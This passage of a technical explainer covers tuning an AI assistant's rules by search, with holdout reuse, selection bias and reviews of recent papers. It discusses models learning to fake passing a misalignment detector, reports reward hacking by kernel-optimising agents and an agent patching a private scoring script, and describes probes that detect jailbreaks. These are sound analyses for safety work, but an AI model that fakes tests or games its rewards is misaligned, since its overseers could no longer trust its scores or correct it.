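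Both formulas assume independent scenarios, but scenarios from the same family are not independent. If each family has m members and the paired results within a family have correlation ρ, the required number of scenarios grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten members and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the required number rises from 460 to about 880. A scenario from a new family therefore adds more information than another scenario from an existing one.

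### Choosing rules that can pass the test

A smaller improvement can be easier to confirm than a larger one if the new version disagrees with the old one on fewer cases. On 460 shared scenarios, new instructions that gain 5 points and disagree with the old ones on 15% of cases have a z-score (the gain divided by its standard error) of 2.8. A new threshold that gains only 3 points but disagrees with the old one on 4% of cases has a z-score of about 3.3.

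In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) built the later test into the search. They study policies that assign treatments, such as a medical intervention, using records from an existing policy whose assignment probabilities are known. To estimate how a new policy would have performed, the test gives each recorded outcome Y a weight W, the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment divided by the old policy's. The estimated gain is the average of Y × (W − 1). If the new policy is very different from the old one, a few records get large weights and the rest get almost none, so the estimate is noisy.

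The method looks for policies with a high expected gain and a high expected z-score, where neither can be raised without lowering the other. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the old policy and makes a small but reliable improvement. The policy with the highest expected gain can be much harder to confirm, and under somewhat pathological conditions its z-score approaches zero as the test set grows. In simulations, the method found improvements that passed the test where ordinary optimisation failed.

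The test stays valid because the optimiser cannot see which treatments the test cases received or their outcomes. It gets the training data and the test cases' descriptive features, such as a patient's age. Allowing the same access when tuning the invented refund assistant would be risky, because the messages in a refund case often determine the right decision, and an LLM that read them could work out most of the answers. The shop could, however, safely give the search the number of final-set orders that cost less than £20. A search rewarded for passing the test will tend to select cautious changes over larger ones that are harder to confirm.

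### How repeated looks wear out a reserved set

The shop uses the final set once but the checking set up to ten times, and each result could influence what the search tries next. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how misleading such reuse can become. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 reserved records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so there was nothing to learn. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, kept the 500 strongest and let them vote on each record. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the reserved records, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Each chosen attribute correlated slightly with the reserved labels by chance, and the vote combined these small correlations.

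For a small number of looks, the shop can limit the damage by counting the candidates that might be checked. If K candidates are chosen without any influence from the reserved set, the chance that at least one of them scores more than ε away from its expected score is at most

2K × exp(−2ε²n),

where n is the number of independent scenarios. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give this inequality for a fixed list of classifiers. When earlier answers do influence later candidates, an argument from Dwork and colleagues extends it. K must then include every candidate the search could have submitted under every possible sequence of answers. More detailed answers allow more sequences, so K grows quickly. For ten looks, an error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence, the calculation gives these sizes:

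| What the search learns after each look | Possible candidates, K | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether to continue | 10 | 1,200 |
| Whether the candidate beat the old rules | 1,023 | 2,100 |
| The score to two decimal places | About 10^18 | 9,000 |

In the first row, the checking set determines when the search stops but does not affect what the search proposes. The operator can therefore see the full score, as long as the search receives nothing except the order to stop. These sizes are conservative because they hold for any search, even one that exploits the answers as effectively as possible.

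Some searches need hundreds or thousands of looks, and counting every sequence of answers soon becomes impractical. Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout, a form of reusable holdout, that reveals less at each look. Applied to a checking set, it works as follows:

1. Compute the candidate's average score on the tuning set and on the checking set.
2. Compare the gap between them with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding random noise to the threshold.
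3. If the gap is smaller, return the tuning score.
4. If the gap is larger, return the checking score with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

An answer from step 3 reveals only that the two scores roughly agree. The noise hides the effect of any single reserved scenario. This idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individual records. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen error τ of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the reserved set, but there is a tighter limit on how many can be questions where the tuning score is badly wrong. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, gives that limit as roughly the square of the set's size.

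In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although its threshold left reported accuracies off by up to 0.04. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes carried information, the analyst still found a good classifier. But both experiments used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires. For 100 questions, a budget of 10, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million reserved scenarios. If the 100 candidates were fixed in advance, about 1,660 would be enough. Thresholdout is also a poor fit for some searches, because asking about candidates like the winner in the invented example, which had a selection bias of 0.07, would usually use up some of the budget.

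Blum and Hardt's Ladder answers a narrower question: how good is the best candidate so far? They designed it for the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions, where entrants submit many times against the same hidden labels. For a score where higher is better, the steps are:

1. Choose a step size η, such as 0.02, and display the first candidate's score rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
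2. Compute each new candidate's score on the checking set without displaying it.
3. If it exceeds the displayed best by more than η, display the new score, rounded in the same way.
4. Otherwise, display the old best again.

If the board shows 0.70, a candidate that scores 0.71 leaves it unchanged, while one that scores 0.733 raises it to 0.74. Small gains don't appear on the board, so the search cannot accumulate the ones that come from luck. The displayed score can rise at most about 1/η times, here about 50, however many candidates the search submits.

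The Ladder guarantees that the displayed number stays close to the true score of the best candidate submitted so far, but it does not estimate every candidate's score. With n scenarios and k submissions, its error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The method used at the time by Kaggle, a competition host, has an error that grows as √k. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the Ladder's dependence on n from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ten times as many scenarios would cut the error by a factor of 2.5 instead of 2.2.

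The Ladder's proof also requires a large set, about 280,000 scenarios for 100 submissions, a total error of 0.05 and 95% confidence. With only ten looks, the simple count in the table gives a much better guarantee, so the Ladder is useful only for longer searches. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that a competitor with M accounts raises the number of scenarios needed about M-fold. Similarly, running five parallel searches with separate Ladders on one checking set would require about five times as many scenarios.

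A reserved set probably loses its reliability more slowly in ordinary use than these worst cases suggest. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real Kaggle competition, where the errors on the ordinary leaderboard were mostly no larger than chance would produce. When they deliberately attacked the ordinary leaderboard, its accuracy fell quickly, while the Ladder developed only a small bias. An LLM proposer that reads every score may behave like an ordinary competitor or like the attacker, and the shop cannot know which in advance. Separate methods keep significance tests valid under repeated looks, which matters for the release decision.

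### Choosing with a misalignment test

A misalignment test is meant to detect signs that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Training a model to pass such a test may teach it to hide those signs. People disagree about whether using the test to choose among finished models makes the test unreliable in the same way.

A 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, argues that choosing is much safer. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* imagines a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model needs only a small change to its weights to pass. If developers add the test to the training objective, nearly every misaligned model learns to pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned probably stays at about 10%.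 If they instead train without the test, discard any model that fails and start again with another random idea, Bayes' rule gives

odds of aligned to misaligned = (10 : 90) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 1 : 1.

Half of the models that pass are then aligned. Discarding failures doesn't give any model a reason to fake a pass. Since only 18% of models pass, developers would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does.

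The post illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by looks up the translation.

The post concedes that its numbers depend on its assumptions. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes still has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. The post also concedes that real validation is less random than its example. Developers use earlier validation scores to decide what to try next and usually want the highest score, so they can overfit to validation. According to the post, this is a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to the training objective.

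The reply *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* rejects both the rule that developers should always keep the test out of training and the opposite rule. The odds that a model is aligned after it passes are the odds before the test multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. Training on a test usually lowers this ratio, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned to begin with. If it made the test useless but raised that share from 10% to 60%, developers would do better than the 50% they would get by keeping the test out of training and discarding models that fail. The reply suggests that this could happen if training on the test early, while a model is too weak to fake a pass, gave it values that it kept as it became more capable. In a comment under the original post, dil leik og objected that there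 is nothing special about the mix of models that training happens to produce without the test.

The reply also objects that the training ideas are not independent. The same community produces them all, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do, which still averages 10%. Developers who keep going until a model passes will get a pass in either case, and the chance that the passing model is aligned is then about 35% instead of 50%. If ten models failed before the first pass, the chance is about 19%. A pass after many failures therefore deserves less trust than a pass at the first attempt, so developers should record every failure.

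Neither side tested its claim with an experiment. The original argument is right that a test keeps its error rates if nothing about the candidates depends on its results, and the final set relies on this. The argument applies only partly to an outer loop that sees test scores, because the loop uses each result to choose its next proposal. The loop also often edits the current best candidate, so its candidates resemble each other far more than ideas drawn at random from a list. However, keeping a test in reserve costs less when tuning rules. According to the reply, developers may be able to afford only a few discarded training runs at billions of dollars each. The shop in the invented example can discard hundreds of candidates, so it could put some tests into the score and reserve its most trusted one for the end.

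### Separate signals in a self-improving agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that uses one score to guide an agent's work and another to judge changes to the agent's code. An inner agent writes and revises programs for AI engineering tasks, guided by a public score. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code while the language models stay fixed, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it improves a grade computed on private data that the inner agent never sees. In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Across three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best on the public score, so a search that relied on that score could have accepted them.

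The private grade is hidden only from the inner loop. The outer agent reads the grades of earlier candidates before each proposal, so the private data serves as a tuning set for the outer loop. Four benchmarks that played no part in the run provide better evidence. On all four, the final agent matched or exceeded an agent that people had developed over two years. An earlier agent from the same run did slightly better than the final one on two of them.

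Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, another name for proxy gaming, on a family of tasks absent from the search. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train real models. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it seemed more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of its speedup in real training, or crashed there. Across 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, the rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% for an agent from the middle of the run and 32% for the final one, a total drop of about nine pairs. The human-developed agent's rate was also 39%.

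These results do not show which rewrites reduced the hacking, as Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge. They also cannot show that separating the signals reduced it, because all three agents came from a run that used the separation. One accepted change reminded the model in every coding prompt that hidden data would determine the score and that it should prefer robust solutions. This reminder may explain some or all of the drop in hacking. Another change penalised unusually high scores that might be lucky, but when the researchers replayed the held-out runs, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

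The run also shows why access rules should cover the scoring code. One task's private scoring script had a fault that made every test case fail if any one crashed. The final agent included a patch for this fault. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system could have exploited the faulty evaluation but repaired it instead. But the repair may account for part of the final agent's higher grade.

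## Running the search and checking that it was worth it

With the reserved sets locked away, the shop in the invented example can start the search. Nearly all search methods run the same loop and differ mainly in how they propose the next candidate:

```
archive = {current rules: average score on the tuning set}

repeat until the budget runs out or the evaluator orders a stop:
    candidate = propose(archive)
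    if candidate does not parse or breaks a fixed limit:
        discard it and continue
    runs = simulate(candidate, tuning scenarios with fixed seeds)
    if runs contain a forbidden error:
        mark candidate as ineligible and continue
    archive[candidate] = average score of runs, plus transcripts

return the eligible candidate with the highest average score
```

The cost is the number of candidates times the number of scenarios, times any repeats. Sixty candidates on 200 scenarios take 12,000 simulated conversations.

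### Scoring every candidate on the same scenarios

As in PEGASUS, the loop runs every candidate on the same scenarios with the same random seeds. Suppose candidates A and B each run on n scenarios, and σ is the standard deviation of a single result. The variance of the difference between their averages is

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between A's result and B's result on the same scenario. If each candidate gets its own scenarios, ρ is 0.

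For pass-or-fail results with a pass rate around 70%, σ is about 0.46. With 200 separate scenarios per candidate, the difference in pass rates has a standard error of 0.046, so a real gain of 5 points is hard to tell from noise. If both candidates run on the same 200 scenarios and their results have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls to 0.029. Getting that precision from separate scenarios would take 500 per candidate. The correlation depends on how much of the randomness the shop can repeat. If the company that hosts the LLM doesn't allow a fixed seed, the shop has to run each scenario several times and average the results.

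With a fixed batch, the search can overfit its rules to those scenarios. The shop could instead draw a new batch every round and run both the new candidate and the current best on it. This takes more runs, but it keeps an old candidate from holding first place because of one lucky score.

### Searching over numbers

Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values. Ten values of the confidence threshold make ten candidates, and combining them with ten spending caps makes a hundred. Random search draws each combination independently at random. After n draws, the chance that at least one is in the best 5% of all combinations is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 95% at 59 draws, however many numbers the shop is tuning. Random search also wastes less effort on numbers that don't matter, because each draw tries a new value of every number. Neither method uses earlier scores to choose later candidates,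 so all the candidates can run at once.

Bayesian optimisation does learn from them. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a mean μ and an uncertainty s for any untried setting. It then picks the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, f:

EI = (μ − f) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (μ − f) / s.

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score so far is 0.75. A threshold next to the current best has a predicted score of 0.76 ± 0.01, and one in an unexplored region has a predicted score of 0.74 ± 0.05. Their expected improvements are 0.011 and 0.015, so the method tries the second, even though its predicted score is lower. After each run it refits the model. Choosing candidates this way takes some computing time, which is worthwhile when each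 measurement requires hundreds of conversations.

Evolution strategies keep a whole distribution of candidates. The best known, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), repeats these steps:

1. Draw a handful of candidates from a normal distribution with mean m, step size σ and covariance matrix C. The usual default for five numbers is eight candidates.
2. Score them and rank them.
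3. Move m to a weighted average of the better half.
4. Stretch C along the directions in which the better candidates lay.
5. Increase σ if recent moves pointed the same way, and reduce it if they cancelled out.

In the invented example, a higher weight on order value may help only if the weight on account age falls. Step 4 learns such combinations. But the method needs many candidates, and noise in the ranking can move the mean in the wrong direction.

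### Searching over text and code

A search over text can't average two candidates as a search over numbers can, so it needs another way to propose new ones. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses an LLM for this. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its archive, usually one with a high score, and shows the LLM that program, some others and their scores. The LLM proposes an edit, and an automatic evaluator scores the edited program, which may then enter the archive. OpenEvolve is an open-source program built on the same idea.

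GEPA, the prompt search described earlier, keeps as a potential parent any candidate that does best on at least one tuning task, even if its average score is mediocre. For the refund assistant, this might preserve a wording that handles damaged parcels well, and the LLM could later combine it with a better general instruction.

The following figures are rough guides, since noise and the difficulty of the task both matter.

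| Method | Rules it suits | Candidates usually needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search | One or two numbers | 10 to 100 |
| Random search | Several numbers, of which few matter | About 60 or more |
| Bayesian optimisation | Up to about 20 numbers, with slow or costly runs | 30 to 300 |
| CMA-ES | 5 to 100 numbers that interact | Hundreds to thousands |
| LLM-driven evolution | Instructions and code | Dozens to thousands |

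### Evolving rules for six agents

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to write a constitution, a list of plain-English rules, for a society of six LLM agents. The agents live on a 6 by 6 grid for 40 turns and see only the squares around them. Three need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. On each turn an agent can move, gather, deposit, send a message, give something away, rest, steal or attack. Every ten turns an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least.

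All six agents read the same rules, and each run gets the score

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C).

P is productivity, the average progress on the two buildings. V is the share of agents alive at the end, and C is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. Since the Overseer removes four of the six agents, V cannot exceed one third, and the highest possible score is 0.6.

The search started from rules that told agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and look after themselves. It kept three populations, called islands, of ten constitutions each. In each of 30 iterations, an LLM revised one parent constitution per island, and the revision was scored in two simulated runs. Every fifth iteration, the best 20% of each island moved to the next island. A MAP-Elites archive preserved variety by sorting constitutions into an 8 by 8 grid, according to score and number of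 rules, and keeping the best in each cell. The search took about 180 simulations and cost between $50 and $100.

The best constitution has seven rules in order of priority. An agent carrying something its team needs must deposit it at once. Under lower rules, agents move towards whatever their team lacks most, broadcast only when they find a rich cluster of resources, and attack only if attacked. Kumar and colleagues compared this constitution with a human-written one ("be helpful", "be harmless", "be honest") and one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt. Each figure below is an average over ten runs.

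| Constitution | 0.5P | 0.3V | −0.2C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.149 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude | 0.254 | 0.100 | −0.018 | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 0.456 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.556 |

(The parts in Claude's row add up to 0.336, but the reported total is 0.332.)

Survival is the same in all three rows because the Overseer leaves two agents alive whatever the rules are, unless the agents kill one another. Neither the human-written nor the evolved rules led to any conflict, so the gain of 0.307 over the human-written rules comes entirely from productivity, which rose from 30% to 91%. Of the gain over Claude's rules, about 0.20 comes from higher productivity and 0.02 from less conflict. Kumar and colleagues also report that the evolved rules still score higher than the human-written ones when the three weights change, but this is almost guaranteed because the two differ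 only in productivity.

They attribute much of the gain to agents communicating less. Messages and gifts made up 62.2% of agents' actions under the human-written rules and 0.9% under the evolved ones. This must explain some of the difference, because agents can't gather on a turn they use to send a message. But the search history suggests that it was not the main cause. The largest increase came at iteration 18, from 0.254 to 0.517, under a constitution that still had agents using a quarter of their actions socially. The iteration 23 constitution, under which agents sent almost no messages, added only another 0.06.

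### How well the evaluation supports the result

The ten runs behind the 0.556 are not all new. Two come from the search itself, where this constitution reached the highest score of any, 0.577. If those two runs averaged 0.577, the other eight averaged

(10 × 0.556 − 2 × 0.577) / 8 ≈ 0.551.

Selection favored the two search runs, but leaving them out lowers the average by only 0.005, so the large lead over both baselines remains. However, the appendix gives a range of 0.550 to 0.570 for the ten runs, and two runs within that range cannot average the peak of 0.577. Either the peak came from other runs or one of the figures is wrong.

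The reported productivity also conflicts with the description of the simulator. The group loses an agent every ten turns, so its members have 180 turns in total. According to the appendix, an agent gathers one unit per turn, while the two buildings need 300 units, so the agents could not have reached 91% even if they had only gathered. The reported average of 15.3 gathers per agent comes to only about 92 units. The simulator presumably works differently from its description, perhaps by allowing larger amounts per gather. All the constitutions ran in the same simulator, so the comparison between them may still hold, but it is hard to know exactly what P measured.

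All ten runs also used the same environment as the search, with the same grid size, teams, targets and Overseer. Repeating the runs therefore shows how much the score varies by chance in that environment, but not whether the rules would work in another one.

The comparison with Claude is weaker than it looks. According to the paper, Claude knew the objective, but its prompt omits the formula for S and states that there is no explicit winner. The prompt also states that agents can carry only one resource at a time, whereas the appendix lists unlimited capacity. The LLM in the search received the score, productivity and conflict rate of the constitution it was revising. Its prompt also asked whether the rules were specific enough and whether agents were wasting turns, which are the two qualities that the paper credits evolution with discovering.

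Claude wrote one draft, while the search tried about 90. A fairer baseline would have been to ask Claude for 90 separate drafts, run each twice and keep the best. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the result came from evolution, the feedback or the number of attempts.

The same problem affects the comparison between one island and three. Three searches with a single island peaked at 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, and two searches with three islands peaked at 0.577 and 0.530. But in the published procedure, three islands test three candidates per iteration, so one full three-island search tests as many candidates as the three single-island searches combined. The best single-island result, 0.536, lies between the two three-island results. On this evidence, running three separate searches and keeping the best may work just as well as letting populations exchange members.

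### Whether the evolved rules transfer

Two follow-up papers from overlapping groups of researchers tested the rules under new conditions. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, ran the grid-world constitution for 80 turns with ten random seeds, each of which placed the resources differently. Agents could now send a message and act in the same turn. The evolved rules scored 0.458 on average, against 0.319 for rules that the agents proposed and voted on themselves and 0.257 with no constitution. No agents survived 80 turns, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier 0.556. The evolved rules kept an advantage even though talking no longer used up a turn, which is another reason to doubt that silence explains most of that advantage.

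This is some evidence that the rules transfer to new layouts and longer runs, but the test was not fully separate from the selection because, according to the appendix, the reported rules for each environment are the ones with the highest average over the same ten seeds. The comparison also left out the human-written and Claude-written constitutions.

A clearer test of transfer used a public goods game. Each of six players receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among the surviving players. The search ran at m = 1.5, a value at which the group earns most if everyone contributes everything. It produced rules to contribute all ten tokens and to punish anyone who gives less. Niranjani and colleagues then applied those rules unchanged at lower values of m.

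| Multiplier m | No rules | Rules the agents voted on | Rules evolved at m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At m = 0.75, the pool returns less than players put in, so they do better by keeping their tokens. The evolved rules still make players contribute and therefore fall from first place to last. Their score hardly changes because it measures wealth relative to what full contribution would earn at the same multiplier. The loss shows up only in a comparison with players who have no rules.

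In a third environment, a trading game, the system scored no better with evolved rules than with no rules, even under the conditions used to tune them. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that good bargaining depends too much on the other side's private information for a fixed rule to help.

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, tested the grid-world rules against an opponent that adapts. They enlarged the grid to 8 by 8, removed the Overseer and gave three agents the evolved constitution. An LLM-driven search then rewrote the rules of three rival agents for 30 generations to maximise the rivals' lead. The rivals never got ahead and trailed by 0.27 on average. However, a hand-written 20-line program that walks up to opponents and attacks them killed every agent that followed the evolved constitution by turn 8. The search had missed this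 simple strategy, so its failure to beat the rules is weak evidence that they are robust.

The paper also shows that results can decline during a search when each candidate gets too few runs. When the rivals' only goal was to lower the other side's score, their results with two runs per candidate peaked at 0.871 in generation 5 and fell to 0.508 by generation 30. With five runs per candidate, they ended at 0.825. Doubling the generations to 60 while keeping two runs per candidate did not help, as the result had fallen back to 0.516 by the end.

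In other searches, the LLM sometimes wrote rules with syntax errors, and the system saved some of them as parents without checking that they loaded. Their descendants failed to load too, and one search lost generations 2 to 10 as a result. The parsing check in the loop at the start of this section prevents this.

None of these experiments tests whether rules evolved against an opponent are more robust than rules evolved without one, and the paper does not claim that they are. The experiments also do not show how the human-written constitution would have performed against the same rivals.

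### Spending the same budget differently

A search can look successful just because it makes many attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares harness evolution, which searches over the code and prompts around a model, with simply trying each task several times. The comparison used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands on a computer. Every method started from the same minimal harness and was allowed five attempts per task.

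In one condition, the agents had no access to the tests that determine whether a solution works, so those making independent attempts had to pick their own best answer. In the other condition, the tests guided the revisions and identified correct answers. The figures are percentages averaged over three models.

| How the method used its budget | Solved without access to tests | Solved at least once in five attempts, with tests |
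|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 68.2 | 67.6 (one attempt) |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Evolving one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Revising the harness separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Evolving one harness for all tasks came last among the methods that used the full budget, with or without the tests. Without the tests, it did slightly worse than a single attempt. With them, the evolved harness raised the single-attempt success rate from 67.6% to only 69.7%, even though the search had used the same tasks. Most of its apparent gain therefore came from having five attempts.

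The column without tests is more relevant to the refund assistant, because in real use the assistant can't make five decisions for a customer and use an answer key to pick the right one.

Matching budgets in this way may understate the value of a search, because repeated attempts need extra computation on every future task, whereas the search runs only once. A tuned harness could lose the comparison in the table and still be worth the search over thousands of later cases, provided that it works on tasks outside the search. Wang and colleagues also tested whether it does. They evolved a harness on 45 of the tasks, chose the best version using another ten and measured it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. One model gained 1.2 points, one didn't change and one lost 1.4.

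This result is discouraging, but it comes from a small test. With 34 tasks and two runs of each, one extra success raises a model's score by about 1.5 points, so the test could have missed a modest real gain. The search was also short, with five rounds compared with about 60 candidates in a typical Meta-Harness run. Wang and colleagues also point out that the benchmark may leave little room for improvement, because a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks that current models can solve.

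Wang and colleagues found much larger gains in long games that give detailed feedback. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar visual game, and its score reflects how efficiently it plays compared with people. Each agent had 2,000 actions per game. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 over 25 games with a fixed harness and 77.5 with one it could revise during play. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. When the agents could revise only their memory, they gained less, averaging 59.3 and 25.9 respectively. Agents that could revise the harness wrote useful tools, such as one that compares successive frames. On five other games with a 12-hour limit, revising the harness raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

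In these experiments the agent adapted its harness to each game separately, and the reported score was its best in that game. The results show that revising a harness can be a good way to work on one long, unfamiliar problem. They don't show that the revised harness would help in another game, so they aren't evidence that a shop could tune its rules on simulated customers and use them on real ones.

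*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) offers some evidence of gains on unseen tasks. A single LLM with fixed weights played text-based games and rewrote its own harness. It gained between 15 and 39 percentage points of progress in four groups of moderately difficult games. In two groups of simple puzzle games, Zhou set aside 20% of the tasks, and the rewritten harnesses reached success rates of 0.98 and 1.00 on them. The 0.98 is labelled "best-test", and if that means the highest of several test results, it is somewhat inflated. In NetHack, by far the hardest game, rewriting the harness did not help, because the model seldom made enough progress for the scores to guide a revision.

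Together, these studies suggest that a search is most likely to improve results when the current rules limit the model's performance and the feedback is detailed enough to show how. They give less reason to expect gains when the model's own ability is the limit or when the current rules already bring out most of that ability.

### A search for better misuse detectors

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) develops probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to search over the code that defines the probe's structure, starting from an existing design and aiming to reduce a weighted combination of false alarms and missed attacks. The resulting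 probe outperformed the baselines on separate test data, with a probability of more than 95% when the researchers resampled the results.

The improvement measured during the search is a poor guide to the improvement on the test data. The search weighted the two kinds of error somewhat differently from the final evaluation. The test data also included long prompts, existing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and automatically generated attacks, none of which appeared in the training or validation data. A design that handles short, familiar prompts better may gain much less on these, so the test improvement will probably be smaller than the search scores suggest.

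The data sets differed partly because training a probe on long prompts takes more than ten times as much compute for similar results, and a search multiplies that compute by the number of candidates. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained on short prompts and looked for designs that would also work on long ones. Any team whose simulator needs a lot of compute will be similarly tempted to search on cases that need little. This can be sensible, as long as the final set includes the cases that need more.

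They also describe a much simpler search, which is to train many probes with the same structure and keep the one that does best on validation data. This is possible because such probes vary a lot depending on their random starting weights. The chosen probes also did better on the test data. To measure how much AlphaEvolve's redesigns help, one would give this simpler method the same number of training runs and compare the best probe from each method on the test set.

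### Deciding whether to search at all

A matched comparison after the search reveals whether the money was well spent, but by then it has gone. Kumaresan (2026), in *Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help*, proposes a screening rule that a team commits to before building the search. The rule concerns searches over a neural network's weights or structure, which commonly cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as the training they surround. The team first tries several cheap methods and measures each one's gain over the untuned system, using the same measure that will judge the final result. It then calculates

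R = s / G,

where s is the gain from the best one-step calculation, such as ranking weights by the size of their gradients, and G is the best gain from any of the cheap methods. If R is at least 90%, the team skips the outer loop.

In Kumaresan's main example, the plan was to use an evolutionary search to choose a small share of a model's adjustable weights to change. A one-step ranking by gradient size scored 0.324 when it chose 1% of the weights, while changing all of them scored 0.302. The one-step ranking was therefore the best of the low-compute methods and R was about 1, so Kumaresan did not build the search. The screening took 50 to 70 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 400 or more for the first part of the search.

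The rule has a weakness because G includes only methods that need little compute. R therefore equals 1 whenever the one-step calculation is the best of them, even if a full search could do far better. Kumaresan writes that a task with R below 90% where the outer loop still fails would refute the rule. But skipping a search that would have worked is a more worrying error, and a team that always follows the rule would never discover it.

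The evidence is also limited. It comes from one author at one lab, and the only case where an outer loop beat the one-step method was an artificial task designed to favour the loop. Some direct support comes from an earlier stage of the project behind the main example. Kumaresan built an evolutionary search, and a control with random selections beat it by 0.906 to 0.805, but that comparison used only two random seeds.

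Kumaresan used R more loosely in a later case, which involved choosing eight of 64 worked examples to put in a prompt for classifying news articles. A step-by-step selection that needed little compute reached an accuracy of 0.762, and a random search with the outer loop's full budget reached 0.785. Kumaresan divided the first by the second to get 97% and skipped the evolutionary search. However, the original formula uses gains rather than accuracies. If an untuned prompt had scored 0.70, for example, the gains would be 0.062 and 0.085, their ratio would be 73%, and the search would have been worth building under the rule.

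The advice to try simpler methods first doesn't depend on the 90% threshold. In the invented example, the shop could test ten thresholds and ask an LLM for 60 independent drafts of the instructions, each written without seeing any scores. It could then run the evolutionary search with 60 candidates and score both winners and the current rules on the same fresh scenarios. Suppose the current rules get 0.72, the best independent draft 0.78 and the evolved rules 0.79. The evolved rules improve on the current ones by 0.07, but independent drafting alone gives 0.06 of that improvement.

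## How much of the best score is luck

The shop in the invented example scored both winners on fresh scenarios because selection bias makes a winner's search score too high on average, even with a perfect simulator and an error-free judge.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Take a fixed list of candidates. Let X_k be the observed score of candidate k and μ_k its expected score in the simulator. The highest observed score is never below the score of any particular candidate, so its average over many fresh draws of the scenarios is at least μ_k for every k:

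E[max X_k] ≥ max μ_k.

The winner, w, may not be the best candidate, so μ_w is at most max μ_k. The average selection bias therefore can't be negative:

E[X_w − μ_w] ≥ E[max X_k] − max μ_k ≥ 0.

The argument holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve and aren't independent across candidates. The bias disappears only if the same candidate would win no matter which scenarios were drawn.

Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) introduced the name and showed that when someone estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option is worth less than its estimate on average. For three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the average shortfall depends on how far apart the true values are.

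| Spacing between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
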